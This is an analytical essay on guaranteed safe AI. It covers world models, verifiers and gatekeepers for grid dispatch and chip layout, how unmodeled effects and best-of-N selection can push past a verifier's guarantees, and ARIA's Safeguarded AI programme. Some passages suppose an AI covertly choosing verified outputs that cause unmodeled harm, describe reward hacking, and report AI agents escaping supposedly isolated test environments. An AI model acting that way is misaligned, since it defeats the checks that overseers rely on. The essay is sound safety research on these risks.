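# Is the unmodeled influence of verified AI outputs negligible in narrow technical domains?

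## Verified outputs, and what an AI does on a grid or a chip

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of AI safety proposals that would let a powerful AI system act on the world only through outputs that carry a mathematical guarantee, either a proof that the output will not cause certain stated harms or a proven limit on the probability that it will. The guarantee holds relative to a mathematical model of the world, and every such model leaves things out. Supporters argue that effects through the omitted parts are too small to matter in a narrow technical domain, which has a fixed task, a listed set of devices to control and mature engineering models. Critics answer that operators, markets and institutions also react to what an AI produces, and that engineering models rarely include them. Electricity grid control and computer chip layout are useful cases for examining this disagreement because engineers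 in both fields already test proposed actions against detailed models before carrying them out.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the approach as having three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. On a grid, it would include the equations that relate the power each generator injects to the flow on each line. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. It uses the world model's variables, so it can cover only what the model contains. A rule that no line may exceed its rating requires a model that includes line flows, and a rule that no hospital may lose power requires one that includes hospitals. The verifier checks whether an output meets the specification in the world model. A verified output is one that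 the verifier has accepted, which allows the AI system to release it.

A formal proof that the specification holds for all inputs is a stronger guarantee than a sound probability bound, which shows only that the true chance of a violation is no higher than a stated figure. An estimate that approaches the right answer as computing time grows is weaker still. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and accept only levels 8 and above. A level 8 verifier still relies on estimation, but it has a formula for how much it has left unchecked after a finite amount of computation.

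An untrusted AI can work inside this scheme if something else decides which of its outputs are released. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), calls this arrangement a gatekeeper. AI models help human experts write the world model and the specification, and teams of people audit the result. An AI then submits an action, or a whole controller, with a proof certificate, which records the argument in enough detail for a much simpler program to check. If the check succeeds, the output is released. Nobody needs to understand the AI that produced it. The scheme relies instead on the checker, which Dalrymple and colleagues think could be a few hundred lines of human-written code, and on the world model and specification.

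The barrier certificate, one item on Dalrymple's list, shows why checking a solution is easier than finding one. Let x be the state of a system, such as the frequency and power flows of a grid. The AI supplies a function B(x) that is zero or negative at every permitted starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never rises as the system evolves under the world model's equations. B therefore stays at or below zero along any trajectory from a permitted start, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. Finding a suitable B may take an enormous search. Checking its properties takes far less work and covers infinitely many trajectories at once, provided that the real system follows the equations.

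Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a runtime monitor that checks whether observations still fit the world model during operation. If they stop fitting, a simpler backup controller takes over and can bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest verifying a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass again or shut down.

The third condition of Definition 3.1 in their paper matters most for narrow domains. It requires that "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that bear on the safety specification "should be modelled (and if feasible conservatively overapproximated) by the world model". A sound overapproximation is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more, so a proof about the model also holds for the real system. The condition fails when a controller's outputs can change an omitted variable (a quantity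 the model does not represent) and that variable can in turn cause something the specification forbids.

How demanding this condition is depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a world model need not be complete, only detailed enough for the specification and the context of use. A modest specification therefore makes the condition easier to meet but provides less safety. If the specification covers only line flows, the condition doesn't cover a price spike that the controller causes, unless the spike feeds back into the flows. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and legibly, so they propose a nondeterministic model, which lists what a person might do without assigning probabilities. The proof must then hold for every case on the list. Much of the disagreement about grids and chips is over whether engineers have written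 such lists and whether the lists cover enough cases.

Dalrymple and colleagues also account for a model that is sometimes wrong. If the model errs with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a controller proven safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. The bound for a year is about 90 per cent if ε is one in a million, and about 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a hundred million. The proof assumes a value for ε, which has to come from evidence about the world.

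### What a grid controller sends out

Grid operators must match generation to demand from second to second. When the two differ, the grid's frequency moves away from its target of 50 hertz in Europe or 60 in North America. In the organised wholesale markets of the United States, dispatch software typically solves an optimisation problem every five minutes and sends each participating power station and large battery a set-point, the number of megawatts to produce or absorb. Between those instructions, a system called automatic generation control adjusts a smaller group of units every few seconds to correct the frequency.

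A grid controller manages voltage by sending target voltages to generators and to the inverters that connect solar farms and batteries, adjusting transformer ratios by moving tap changers, and switching banks of capacitors and reactors in or out. Automatic regulators hold the targets locally within seconds, while operators revise the targets and switch the larger devices over minutes or hours. Set-points, taps and switches are the actuators, the means by which an output affects the grid. An AI that ran dispatch and voltage control would output only a list of numbers and switch positions at each interval.

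A proof about such a list would take roughly this form. Write u for the set-points, d for demand together with wind and solar output, and k for the component that has just failed, with k = 0 if nothing has. For every d inside a stated forecast range, and for every single failure k:

- the flow on each line stays at or below its rating;
- the voltage at each node stays in its permitted band, often within about 5 per cent of the nominal value;
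- the frequency stays above the level at which protective relays start to disconnect customers.

The N−1 rule requires a grid to survive any single failure. A computer can check these failures one by one because there are finitely many. Demand and weather vary continuously, so no number of simulated cases can cover every condition, but a proof could.

Control rooms use contingency analysis rather than proofs of this kind. Software estimates the present state of the grid, simulates a list of possible outages and warns of any that would overload equipment. The method is well tested, but it examines only chosen cases from one estimated starting point. Hendrik Hamann, a chief AI scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told a US Department of Energy summit in July 2026 that there can be billions of plausible scenarios and that operators evaluate a handful, according to POWER Magazine's *AI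 Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. The dispatch optimiser keeps power flows within line limits for the forecast it receives, but it usually does this using a linear approximation of the network equations that treats voltages as fixed. Even a flawless proof relative to that approximation would not cover voltage limits.

Most of the grid AI described in reports informs people or other software and does not control generators. Operators in the United States and elsewhere use it to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict swings in supply and demand, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. Fault isolation comes closest to control, because it ends with switches opening around a damaged stretch of line. RAND also describes AI that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings, on the customers' side of the meter. Utilities also use AI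 for forecasting and for deciding which equipment to maintain first, according to Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (2026). An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Such outputs are unlike a certificate that a small program can check, and Wilden names the inability to audit them as one obstacle to wider use.

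Other projects are still in research or testing. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes tools that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are evaluating, which would advise operators during wildfires, hurricanes and attacks. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reports that Hamann's group trains models on voltages, power and frequency to speed up the studies done before a new grid connection, and that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for the same planning problem.

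A result from Google DeepMind (2026) comes closer to the dispatch problem itself. Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and repeatedly improve programs, to AC optimal power flow, the task of choosing set-points under the full nonlinear network equations. The share of cases in which a trained neural network found a feasible solution, one that satisfies the equations and the limits, rose from 14 per cent to over 88 per cent. The neural network's answer would still fail a check in up to 12 per cent of cases, which is a good reason to have a checker. Feasibility in one case is also a weaker property than the guarantee sketched above, which has to hold across a range of demand and for every single failure.

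### What a chip placement is, and which checks it passes

A chip design starts as a description of what the circuit should compute, often in a language called Verilog. Software turns the description into a netlist, which lists the components, from large memory blocks to millions of tiny logic cells, and the connections between them. A placement assigns each component a position on the silicon, and routing software then draws the wires. A good placement keeps wires short and avoids congestion, which makes the finished chip faster and reduces its power use. The final product is the actuator, a file of geometric shapes that the manufacturer uses to make the masks for fabrication.

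AlphaChip, a system from Google DeepMind, treats chip layout as a game. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* explains that the system starts from a blank grid, places one component at a time, and receives a reward for the quality of the final layout. Its neural network represents the connections between components, which lets it apply what it learned on one chip to the next. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in its AI accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). By Google DeepMind's own assessment, the layouts are superhuman.

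The safety of AlphaChip's placements depends on sign-off, the stage when engineers check a layout before sending it to the factory. They run these checks on any layout, whether a person or a program produced it. AlphaChip itself does not prove anything about its placements.

| Check | What it establishes | Is it a formal proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence checking | Two descriptions of the circuit compute the same function for every input | Yes |
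| Layout versus schematic | The drawn shapes connect up into the intended circuit | An exact comparison, relative to rules for reading circuits out of shapes |
| Design-rule check | Widths and spacings obey the manufacturer's rules | No; it covers the whole layout, but the rules rest on manufacturing experience |
| Static timing analysis | Signals on every path arrive in time, given assumed worst-case delays | A conservative bound relative to the delay models |
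| Voltage-drop and wire-wear analysis | Supply and wires hold up under assumed activity | No; numerical estimation |

Equivalence checking is the clearest example of the kind of verification guaranteed safe AI would need everywhere. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a simulator that tried a billion of them a second would need more than 580 years to finish. An equivalence proof covers them all. But it covers only the circuit's logic, not distances, heat or supply voltage, so it can't show whether the components are well placed on the chip.

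AlphaEvolve also proposed a Verilog rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from a highly optimised arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that engineers had integrated the change into an upcoming TPU. The proposal had to pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still worked correctly. That phrase could cover extensive simulation as well as an equivalence proof, so the case is firm evidence that an AI's output passed strict checks, but weaker evidence that those checks were formal.

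Errors are also easier to correct after release in grid dispatch than in chip layout. A bad set-point lasts until the next instruction, and a runtime monitor can switch to a backup within seconds if the grid stops matching the model. The layout of a finished chip can't be changed. Engineers can test samples and withdraw a faulty product, but by then the verified layout has been built into thousands or millions of chips.

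### ARIA's programme and its change of course

ARIA's programme was to test the gatekeeper idea in practice. In *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the agency committed £59 million over four years and gave grid balancing as an example, noting that balancing Britain's grid had cost £7 billion over 2022/3. Dalrymple, the first director, wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, and real-time power dispatch was first on his list of candidate applications. He anticipated the argument about omitted variables in his criteria for a suitable domain. Scientists should already broadly agree on how the phenomenon works, good measurements should be possible, and small differences in starting conditions should not make outcomes unpredictable. He also wanted the models to represent "all the causal pathways by which task-specific AI deployments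 may cause harm", which is stricter than Definition 3.1.

ARIA had changed its plan by late November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he had expected, so the abilities the programme meant to pay for would probably arrive anyway. ARIA stopped selecting a team for its machine-learning strand, to which it had assigned £18 million, and moved the money to the software tools for writing models and checking proofs. Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration, partly because power grids and water systems now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires.

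ARIA then announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it would drop the applications strand's planned second-phase call, which was for cyber-physical systems such as grids, where software controls physical processes. Existing first-phase projects would run to completion. ARIA reasoned that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market, which removed much of the case for demonstrating a safer way to deploy it. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became its technical advisor.

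In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026 makes cybersecurity the initial focus. It builds on a US defence programme in which formally verified software, including the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), withstood sustained attack on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann still cites grid balancing as a domain where the benefits could reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Energy-system dispatch appears in an appendix of example applications, alongside transport routing and vaccine supply chains. The Safeguarded AI programme is due to end in late 2027. By November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page carried a rolling call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and ARIA had not yet announced the winners of its earlier cybersecurity call. The rolling call has a budget of £20 million for three to six teams, according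 to ARIA's *funding opportunities* page.

The programme will therefore probably end without the large grid demonstration that Dalrymple first proposed, in which an AI would dispatch power subject to a verifier's checks and engineers would compare its record with ordinary operation. Software security is also an easier place to begin, because its world model mostly describes a computer, which people designed to behave predictably, whereas a model of a grid has to include weather, ageing equipment and customers.

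## What "negligible unmodeled influence" means

A model can leave out many details of a grid without making a proof unreliable. An omission matters when it changes the probability of harm. Probability theory has a standard measure for the size of such a change, so we can state the claim of negligible influence as a claim about one number.

For any verified output, the world model gives a probability to each event that might follow. The real probabilities are somewhat different, and nobody knows them exactly. The total variation distance, written d, is the largest gap between the model's probability and the real probability for any one event. Bian and Abate (2017) explain d through a guessing game in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to draw an outcome from the model or from the real system. An observer who knows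 both sets of probabilities then guesses where the outcome came from. The best possible observer is right with probability 1/2 + d/2. If d is 0.01, that is 50.5 per cent of the time.

Let H be the event that an output causes harm, and suppose the proof shows that H has probability at most p in the model. Then

real probability of H ≤ p + d,

because the two probabilities of H can't differ by more than d. A nondeterministic model allows a whole set of distributions, and the proof must bound H at p for every one of them. In that case d is the distance from reality to the nearest distribution in the set. If reality lies inside the set, d is zero and the bound p holds in the real world too. A sound overapproximation achieves exactly this.

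Residual influence therefore adds at most d to the probability of harm. A better proof lowers p but doesn't change d. If p is one in a billion and d is one in a hundred, the bound on the probability of real harm is about one in a hundred.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), from robotics and control research, describes methods that check a system's predicted path while the system runs, after calibrating the predictions on recorded paths that usually come from a simulator. In one worked example, the estimated distance between the calibration data and deployment conditions is about 0.129. The method can allow for a shift of that size, so its guarantee still holds. But a grid operator would learn very little from knowing only that the risk of a blackout was below p + 0.129.

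Any estimate of d also has a chance of being wrong. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap between simulation and reality separately for each component of a system's state, then adds up the bounds' probabilities of failing. With ten components and a failure chance of 1 in 1,000 for each, the combined bound could be wrong 1 time in 100. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) similarly splits leftover risk into modelling error and sampling error, which comes from estimating an average from a finite sample. Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error.

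### Effects, harms and omissions

The distance d covers every event, including harmless ones. Suppose an AI's dispatch pattern leads a few factories to move their night shifts by an hour, and the model has no factories in it. Outcomes in the real world would then differ from the model's predictions almost every day, so d would be close to 1, even if the risk of a blackout had not changed. A large d makes the bound p + d useless, but it doesn't mean the output is dangerous. For safety, it is enough to bound how much more likely H is in reality than in the model. Critics who point out that an AI's outputs move prices or change habits have shown that the outputs have effects through omitted variables, but they still need to connect those effects to H.

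Supporters face a similar problem with the definition of H because it covers only the harms that the specification names. For example, a specification about line flows, frequency and voltage would not count a death in a hospital that lost power during a local outage.

Leaving a variable out is also different from leaving its value open. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a model that can be "agnostic" about a variable. Such a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true without being exact. Similarly, a grid model can allow for a range of demand, whereas one that uses a single forecast offers no protection if the forecast is wrong.

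Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, replied to Ammann that it was "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. If a grid model let every customer do anything at any moment, for example, no dispatch would pass, because all of them might switch on everything at once. A model that allowed a narrower range of behavior would let useful outputs through, but actual behavior may fall outside that range. Ammann accepts that a cautious model will reject some useful outputs. Her example is a model that flags any viral protein able to help a virus enter human cells, which would also reject some useful gene therapies. She thinks the approach suits grids, where the science is solid, and is less suited to problems that depend on individual people whose actions don't average out. The demand of a million households largely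 averages out, but the decision of one control-room operator doesn't.

d can also vary between outputs. A set-point close to yesterday's probably has a small d, because engineers have seen the grid respond to something like it, but an unusual combination of set-points may have a much larger one. "Negligible" might therefore describe the average verified output or the worst one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents that are part of the world they act on, discusses a method that lets people trust a class of actions without trusting each action in it. That is enough if actions are picked from the class at random, but if an AI searches for particular ones, people need a bound on the worst case. The simulation-gap method described above gives such a bound for the gap it measures, since its bound depends on both the state and the control input and covers the whole state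 space.

Intention also matters, because it changes what evidence can show. A dispatch program might raise prices for some customers as a side effect of saving fuel. An AI with aims of its own might choose one of several equally cheap dispatches because it raises prices. Both dispatches could pass the same verifier. Engineers can estimate the accidental effect from past operation, but they can learn little from earlier software about an AI that looks for such effects. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) that sets separate limits for the two kinds of harm. The probability of harm without human malice must be below 1 in 20,000. Half of that limit, 1 in 40,000, is for mistakes, and the other half is for scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims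 that its developers did not intend.

### From one output to a year of outputs

A tiny risk per output can become a large risk over a year. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula bounds how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose that at each step, the chance that the model goes wrong, given that it has been right so far, is at most ε. The chance that it stays right for n steps is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The proof applies whenever the model stays right, so the system is safe with at least that probability.

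Bian and Abate prove the corresponding result for d. If two models of a random process match to within ε at every step, the total variation distance between their histories after k steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, a bound that some pairs of models reach and that never exceeds kε. The result depends on how "match" is defined. Under a simpler definition that other researchers have used, the difference in the probability of reaching some state can approach 1 after two steps, however small ε is.

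The table applies the formula to controllers that act at different intervals.

| Interval between actions | Steps in a year | Yearly safety bound, ε = 1 in a million | Yearly safety bound, ε = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 8,760 | 99.1% | 99.99% |
| Five minutes | 105,120 | 90.0% | 99.9% |
| Four seconds | 7,884,000 | 0.04% | 92.4% |

For five-minute dispatch, keeping the yearly risk below 0.1 per cent requires an ε of about one in 105 million, and testing whether ε is that small is itself hard. The last row shows why ε means little without the step length. A model that is equally reliable hour by hour should have a much smaller ε per step when the steps are four seconds long, so carrying over a value measured on five-minute steps gives a meaningless answer.

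The 90 per cent figure is a lower bound on safety, because the formula assumes that every model error leads to a violation of the specification. If only one error in a hundred did, the yearly risk at an ε of one in a million would be about 0.1 per cent instead of 10. Grid engineers have good reason to expect a small fraction like this, since a flow slightly higher than predicted usually stays below the line's rating. But that fraction also needs evidence, and it may be much higher when the grid is running near its limits.

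The formula requires ε to be an upper bound at every step, whatever has happened before, but it does not require errors to be independent. A model that leaves out the effect of extreme heat on equipment might be right at every five-minute step for years and then go wrong on the first afternoon of a severe heatwave. An ε estimated in mild weather would be too low for that afternoon.

The risk still builds up if engineers verify a controller one day at a time. A day has 288 five-minute steps, so an ε of one in a million gives a daily risk of up to about 0.03 per cent, and 365 days bring the total back to 10 per cent. Daily verification helps if engineers use each day's observations to correct the model, because that lowers ε.

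Some distance measures keep the total small by giving less weight to later steps. *Comparing Labeled Markov Chains* (2025) uses the same (1 − ε) bound in such a measure. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the distance never exceeds about 2ε, however long the process runs. Such discounting is convenient for comparing models, but it would badly understate a power grid's yearly risk, because a blackout in December does as much damage as one in January.

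Chip layout involves far fewer outputs, since the AI might produce one final design in a year. The formula then gives a risk of only ε, though a mistake would appear in every copy of the chip.

### When the error rate depends on the AI

Treating ε as a fixed property of the world model assumes that the outputs don't seek out the model's weak points. Suppose that one verified output in 10,000 is harmful through an omitted path, so a verified output chosen at random carries a risk of 0.01 per cent. Now suppose an AI generates 10,000 candidates independently, all of which pass the verifier, and selects the one with the highest score on some objective. If a harmful candidate always scores higher than every safe one, the AI will select a harmful output whenever at least one appears. The probability of that is

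1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

With 50,000 candidates it is above 99 per cent. The risk per released output is thousands of times higher, even though the model and the verifier are the same.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies this effect in language models whose answers pass through an imperfect safety filter before a second model picks the best-scoring one. Its theorem gives the same 63 per cent for 100 candidates and a harmful share of 1 in 100. The paper also shows that the average errors of both the filter and the scoring model can shrink towards zero while the chance of picking an unsafe answer stays high, as long as the number of candidates grows in proportion. If the filter becomes a hundred times more accurate, the AI can reach the same risk by searching a hundred times as many candidates. Capping how strongly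 the AI can favour particular outputs would limit this amplification but not remove the harmful outputs that the filter lets through.

The 63 per cent figure assumes that the candidates are independent random draws. In practice, an AI may produce many that are nearly identical, so that 10,000 attempts explore far fewer distinct possibilities. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that picking the best of n candidates can return only something the original source could have produced, so the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the source produces it. An output with a probability of one in a trillion will almost never turn up in 10,000 draws. However, an AI that understands the omitted path could design a harmful output directly, and the one in 10,000 figure is then almost useless for estimating the risk.

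The assumption that harmful outputs always outscore safe ones matters even more. If an output's score is unrelated to harm, the selected output is harmful one time in 10,000, however many candidates the AI considers. Between these extremes, the odds that the selected output is harmful are roughly the original odds multiplied by how many times as often harmful outputs reach the top scores as safe ones do. If they do so ten times as often, the risk is about 0.1 per cent. If they do so a thousand times as often, it is about 9 per cent.

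Ordinary optimisation favours harmful outputs when the choices that cause an unmodeled harm also improve the output's score. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. A dispatch program that minimises fuel cost will tend to ramp generators up and down more often if its model leaves out the resulting wear. A layout program that shortens wires will pack components closely, which is a problem if its model underestimates heat. In other cases optimisation reduces the harm. A controller that minimises the heaviest load on any line leaves spare capacity, which also protects against many things the model omits.

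Research on language models has found no single pattern either. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible results of optimising harder against an imperfect score: true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Embedded Agency* describes four forms of Goodhart's law, in which a measure can stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it. The mildest appears with weak optimisation, when choosing the highest score also selects for errors that happen to raise it. The adversarial form, in which something in the search space exploits the measure, tends to appear only when optimisation is powerful. A measure that works well with a weak optimiser may therefore fail with a strong one.

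A robot experiment shows two of these tendencies at once. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a trained model proposed up to 75 short robot movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress on its task. The researchers added errors to the simulator, such as 10 centimetres of random noise in the positions of objects. They counted the selected movements that the faulty simulator had predicted to be safe but that broke a safety rule in an accurate one. As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, this count rose from 95 to 161 with position noise, from 17 to 50 with a simulated arm that responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 with one that responded too strongly.

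Yet across all 60 test cases and all three kinds of error, the share of runs with any violation fell slightly, from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent, as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 75. Even a faulty simulator could identify many real hazards, and more candidates gave it more safe movements to choose from. With an accurate simulator the share fell to 4.5 per cent, so the errors removed about four-fifths of the gain. In some tasks the errors did more harm: when the robot had to place a banana, the share rose from 40 to 80 per cent as the number of candidates grew from 5 to 50, though each figure rests on only ten runs.

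The rising count of missed hazards is the more relevant result for guaranteed safe AI, because a verifier that demands a proof would block every movement the simulator predicts to be unsafe, leaving only the missed hazards. Part of the rise from 95 to 161 may have occurred because the robot made more choices. In that test it made no choice when none of its candidates looked safe, which presumably happened less often with more candidates.

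### Three standards for "negligible"

People who agree on the value of d can still disagree about whether it is negligible. Engineers often compare a risk with a level that society has accepted. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers could have to meet a "societal risk curve", which sets a maximum yearly frequency for harmful events of each size. Accepted levels change as engineering improves. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas the modern failure rate is below 0.4 per cent per decade. Under this standard, p + d must not exceed the limit, so a proof that allows p alone to reach the limit leaves no room for omitted variables.

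Another standard compares the AI with the people and software it would replace. Human dispatchers also rely on models that leave things out, so a human-run grid has residual risk too. An AI could exceed an absolute limit on risk and still be an improvement. The comparison is only fair if it includes the effect of selection, since a dispatcher weighs a few options and an AI weighs thousands.

A third approach sets the expected harm against the benefit, such as the money that an AI saves by balancing a grid more cheaply.

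The same system can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that p + d for an AI dispatcher comes to a 0.5 per cent chance of a large blackout each year. If the regulator's limit is 0.1 per cent, the AI fails that standard by a factor of five. If the chance under human dispatchers is 2 per cent, the AI passes the comparison with them, because its chance of a large blackout is a quarter of theirs. If a large blackout costs £5 billion and the AI saves £200 million a year in balancing costs, it also passes the comparison with its benefit, because its expected blackout cost is at most £25 million a year.

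A chip layout could give the opposite pattern. Suppose an effect missing from the timing model makes 3 in a million chips with an AI's layout fail in their first year, compared with 1 in a million for layouts by human engineers, and the manufacturer accepts 10 in a million. The AI's layout is within the accepted level but causes three times as many failures as existing practice. Whether the extra failures are worth it depends on how much faster the chip is and on what it controls, since a failure in a data centre does less harm than one in a car's brakes.

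Weighing harm against benefit also requires an upper limit on how bad the harm could be. A grid engineer can estimate the damage a blackout would do from past ones. We have no comparable record for harm that a highly capable AI causes deliberately, so even if the probability of such harm is small, we can't confidently estimate the expected harm.

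## The argument from well-understood actuators

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI expect d to be small in narrow technical domains because an output there reaches the world along a short and familiar path. A set-point changes what a generator produces, which changes the flows on the lines, and engineers routinely calculate both effects. The full argument has five premises:

1. An AI's outputs affect the world only through listed actuators. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, describes a gatekeeper that enforces this in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.
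2. Engineers know how those actuators behave within the operating range. Omohundro's example is the set of design rules that semiconductor specialists write for chips.
3. The links between the modelled system and the omitted variables are weak. Dalrymple and colleagues need this to be true when they argue that a world model can be incomplete, although they don't state it as a premise.
4. Nondeterminism covers whatever engineers can't predict, including what people do. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this as well.
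5. Runtime monitors and backup controllers catch any remaining error before it causes harm. Dalrymple and colleagues and Ammann both recommend them.

Nondeterminism and monitoring are a second line of defence in case the physics is incomplete or a link is stronger than expected. A gap in the physics therefore defeats the argument only if it leaves out an effect that also falls outside the nondeterministic model and that the monitor would miss.

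Ammann excludes chatbots because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She also excludes domains dominated by chaotic dynamics and problems that depend on particular individuals. She considers supply chains and grids a good fit.

### Outputs and the list of actuators

In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro writes that proofs about the software are enough for a gatekeeper to stop an adversary that can attack only through the digital channels designers intended. Against physical attacks, he adds, designers also need a model of the device. The premise about actuators therefore depends on isolating the AI, which developers have found difficult. In 2026, AI agents from more than one company reached external computer systems from test environments their developers had thought were isolated, although nobody had formally verified those environments.

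The list of actuators also has to match the real equipment. Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as an approach to AI safety, asks how anyone could know that the machine a proof describes is the machine in front of them. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a certificate to a particular system and show whether anyone has altered that system. This suits a program or a chip, which should stay the same after verification. But a grid changes whenever a crew replaces a transformer or a household installs solar panels, and authentication can't show whether engineers have updated the model to match.

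Even a complete and current list covers only part of what an output does. A set-point instructs a generator, but an operator also sees it on a screen, and it affects prices that traders watch. A model of the generator doesn't include how the operator and traders react. The premise is therefore reasonable for direct physical effects. The unmodeled influence through people who see or respond to the outputs is small only if those people have little influence on the harm, or if the model covers what they might do.

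### Design rules and the operating range

Omohundro argues, under Ammann's post, that engineers avoid most of reality's complexity by designing systems that are simple enough to model. He is replying to the common objection that reality is too complicated to model. A chip manufacturer, for example, forbids layouts that break its design rules, such as those with wires too close together. Designers lose some layouts that would have worked, but the manufacturer's models only have to be right about the layouts that remain.

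Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same idea to physics. They argue that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to present AI systems. A safety specification can require the system to stay within those domains. For example, if a model of an electrical transformer is accurate only up to a certain load, the specification can forbid heavier loads. A proof that the AI meets the specification then also shows that the transformer stays within the range where the model is accurate.

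This works only for variables in the model. If the safe load also depends on moisture in the transformer's insulation, and the model has no variable for moisture, no specification written in the model's terms can keep moisture within range. A physical effect that engineers left out can therefore make the proof unreliable even if the AI obeys every rule.

Prediction requires a starting state as well as a correct theory. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that perfect physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. One of Dickson's main objections concerns collecting such data. Ammann replies that a model needs exact starting values only if it makes exact predictions, so a grid model that allows for a range of demand doesn't need to know the exact demand.

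Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber of the bat and the ball was the hardest part to model, so the developers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot played well enough to beat most people. This is good evidence that a model can leave out fine detail and still be useful. It is weaker evidence for a guarantee because, as Ammann notes, the approximation has no certified limit on its error, and because a wrong prediction loses the robot only a point.

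For machines that make DNA, Omohundro proposes a stricter limit on designs. He would have a biosafety board list the safe sequences and a gatekeeper block everything else, rather than ask a model which sequences are dangerous. A grid operator could similarly release only set-points close to combinations the grid has already handled. That would probably reduce d considerably, but it would also remove much of the reason to use a powerful AI, which is to find better combinations than engineers have tried.

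### Weak links and the passage of time

A mathematical theory supports the claim that weak links don't matter. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) studied systems that almost split into independent blocks. They wrote such a system as a matrix, a table of numbers in which each entry gives the strength of one variable's influence on another. The large entries lie inside the blocks, and those connecting different blocks are close to zero.

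Ando and Simon's illustration is a perfectly insulated building. Its rooms have thick walls, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room soon even out, while the rooms still differ. Much later, the whole building reaches one temperature. Someone predicting a room's temperature can therefore ignore the other rooms when looking an hour ahead, but not a week ahead.

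A calculation with two blocks shows how quickly a weak connection between them can matter. Suppose each block passes 0.1 per cent of its contents to the other at every step. Each step then shrinks the difference between their contents by 0.2 per cent. If the exchanged share is ε, the difference after n steps is (1 − 2ε)ⁿ times its original size. The table assumes five-minute steps, as in grid dispatch.

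| Steps | Time | Gap closed, 0.1% link | Gap closed, 0.01% link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 minutes | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 8 hours | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 days | 86% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 5 weeks | More than 99.9% | 86% |

A link that is ten times weaker takes ten times as long to have the same effect. To keep the closed share below 1 per cent after a year of five-minute steps, the link would have to be weaker than about one part in 21 million per step.

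A controller that keeps acting can have a larger effect than this. In the table, both blocks move towards the middle, but if the AI holds its own block at a fixed level, the other block moves 0.1 per cent of the remaining distance at every step. It covers 1 per cent of the distance in 10 steps and 63 per cent in 1,000, and eventually reaches the AI's level. Customers' habits might respond to a dispatch policy in this way. One unusual evening would change almost nothing, but the same pattern every evening for a year might change when factories run their machines. A proof about the next five minutes can therefore omit links that matter over a year.

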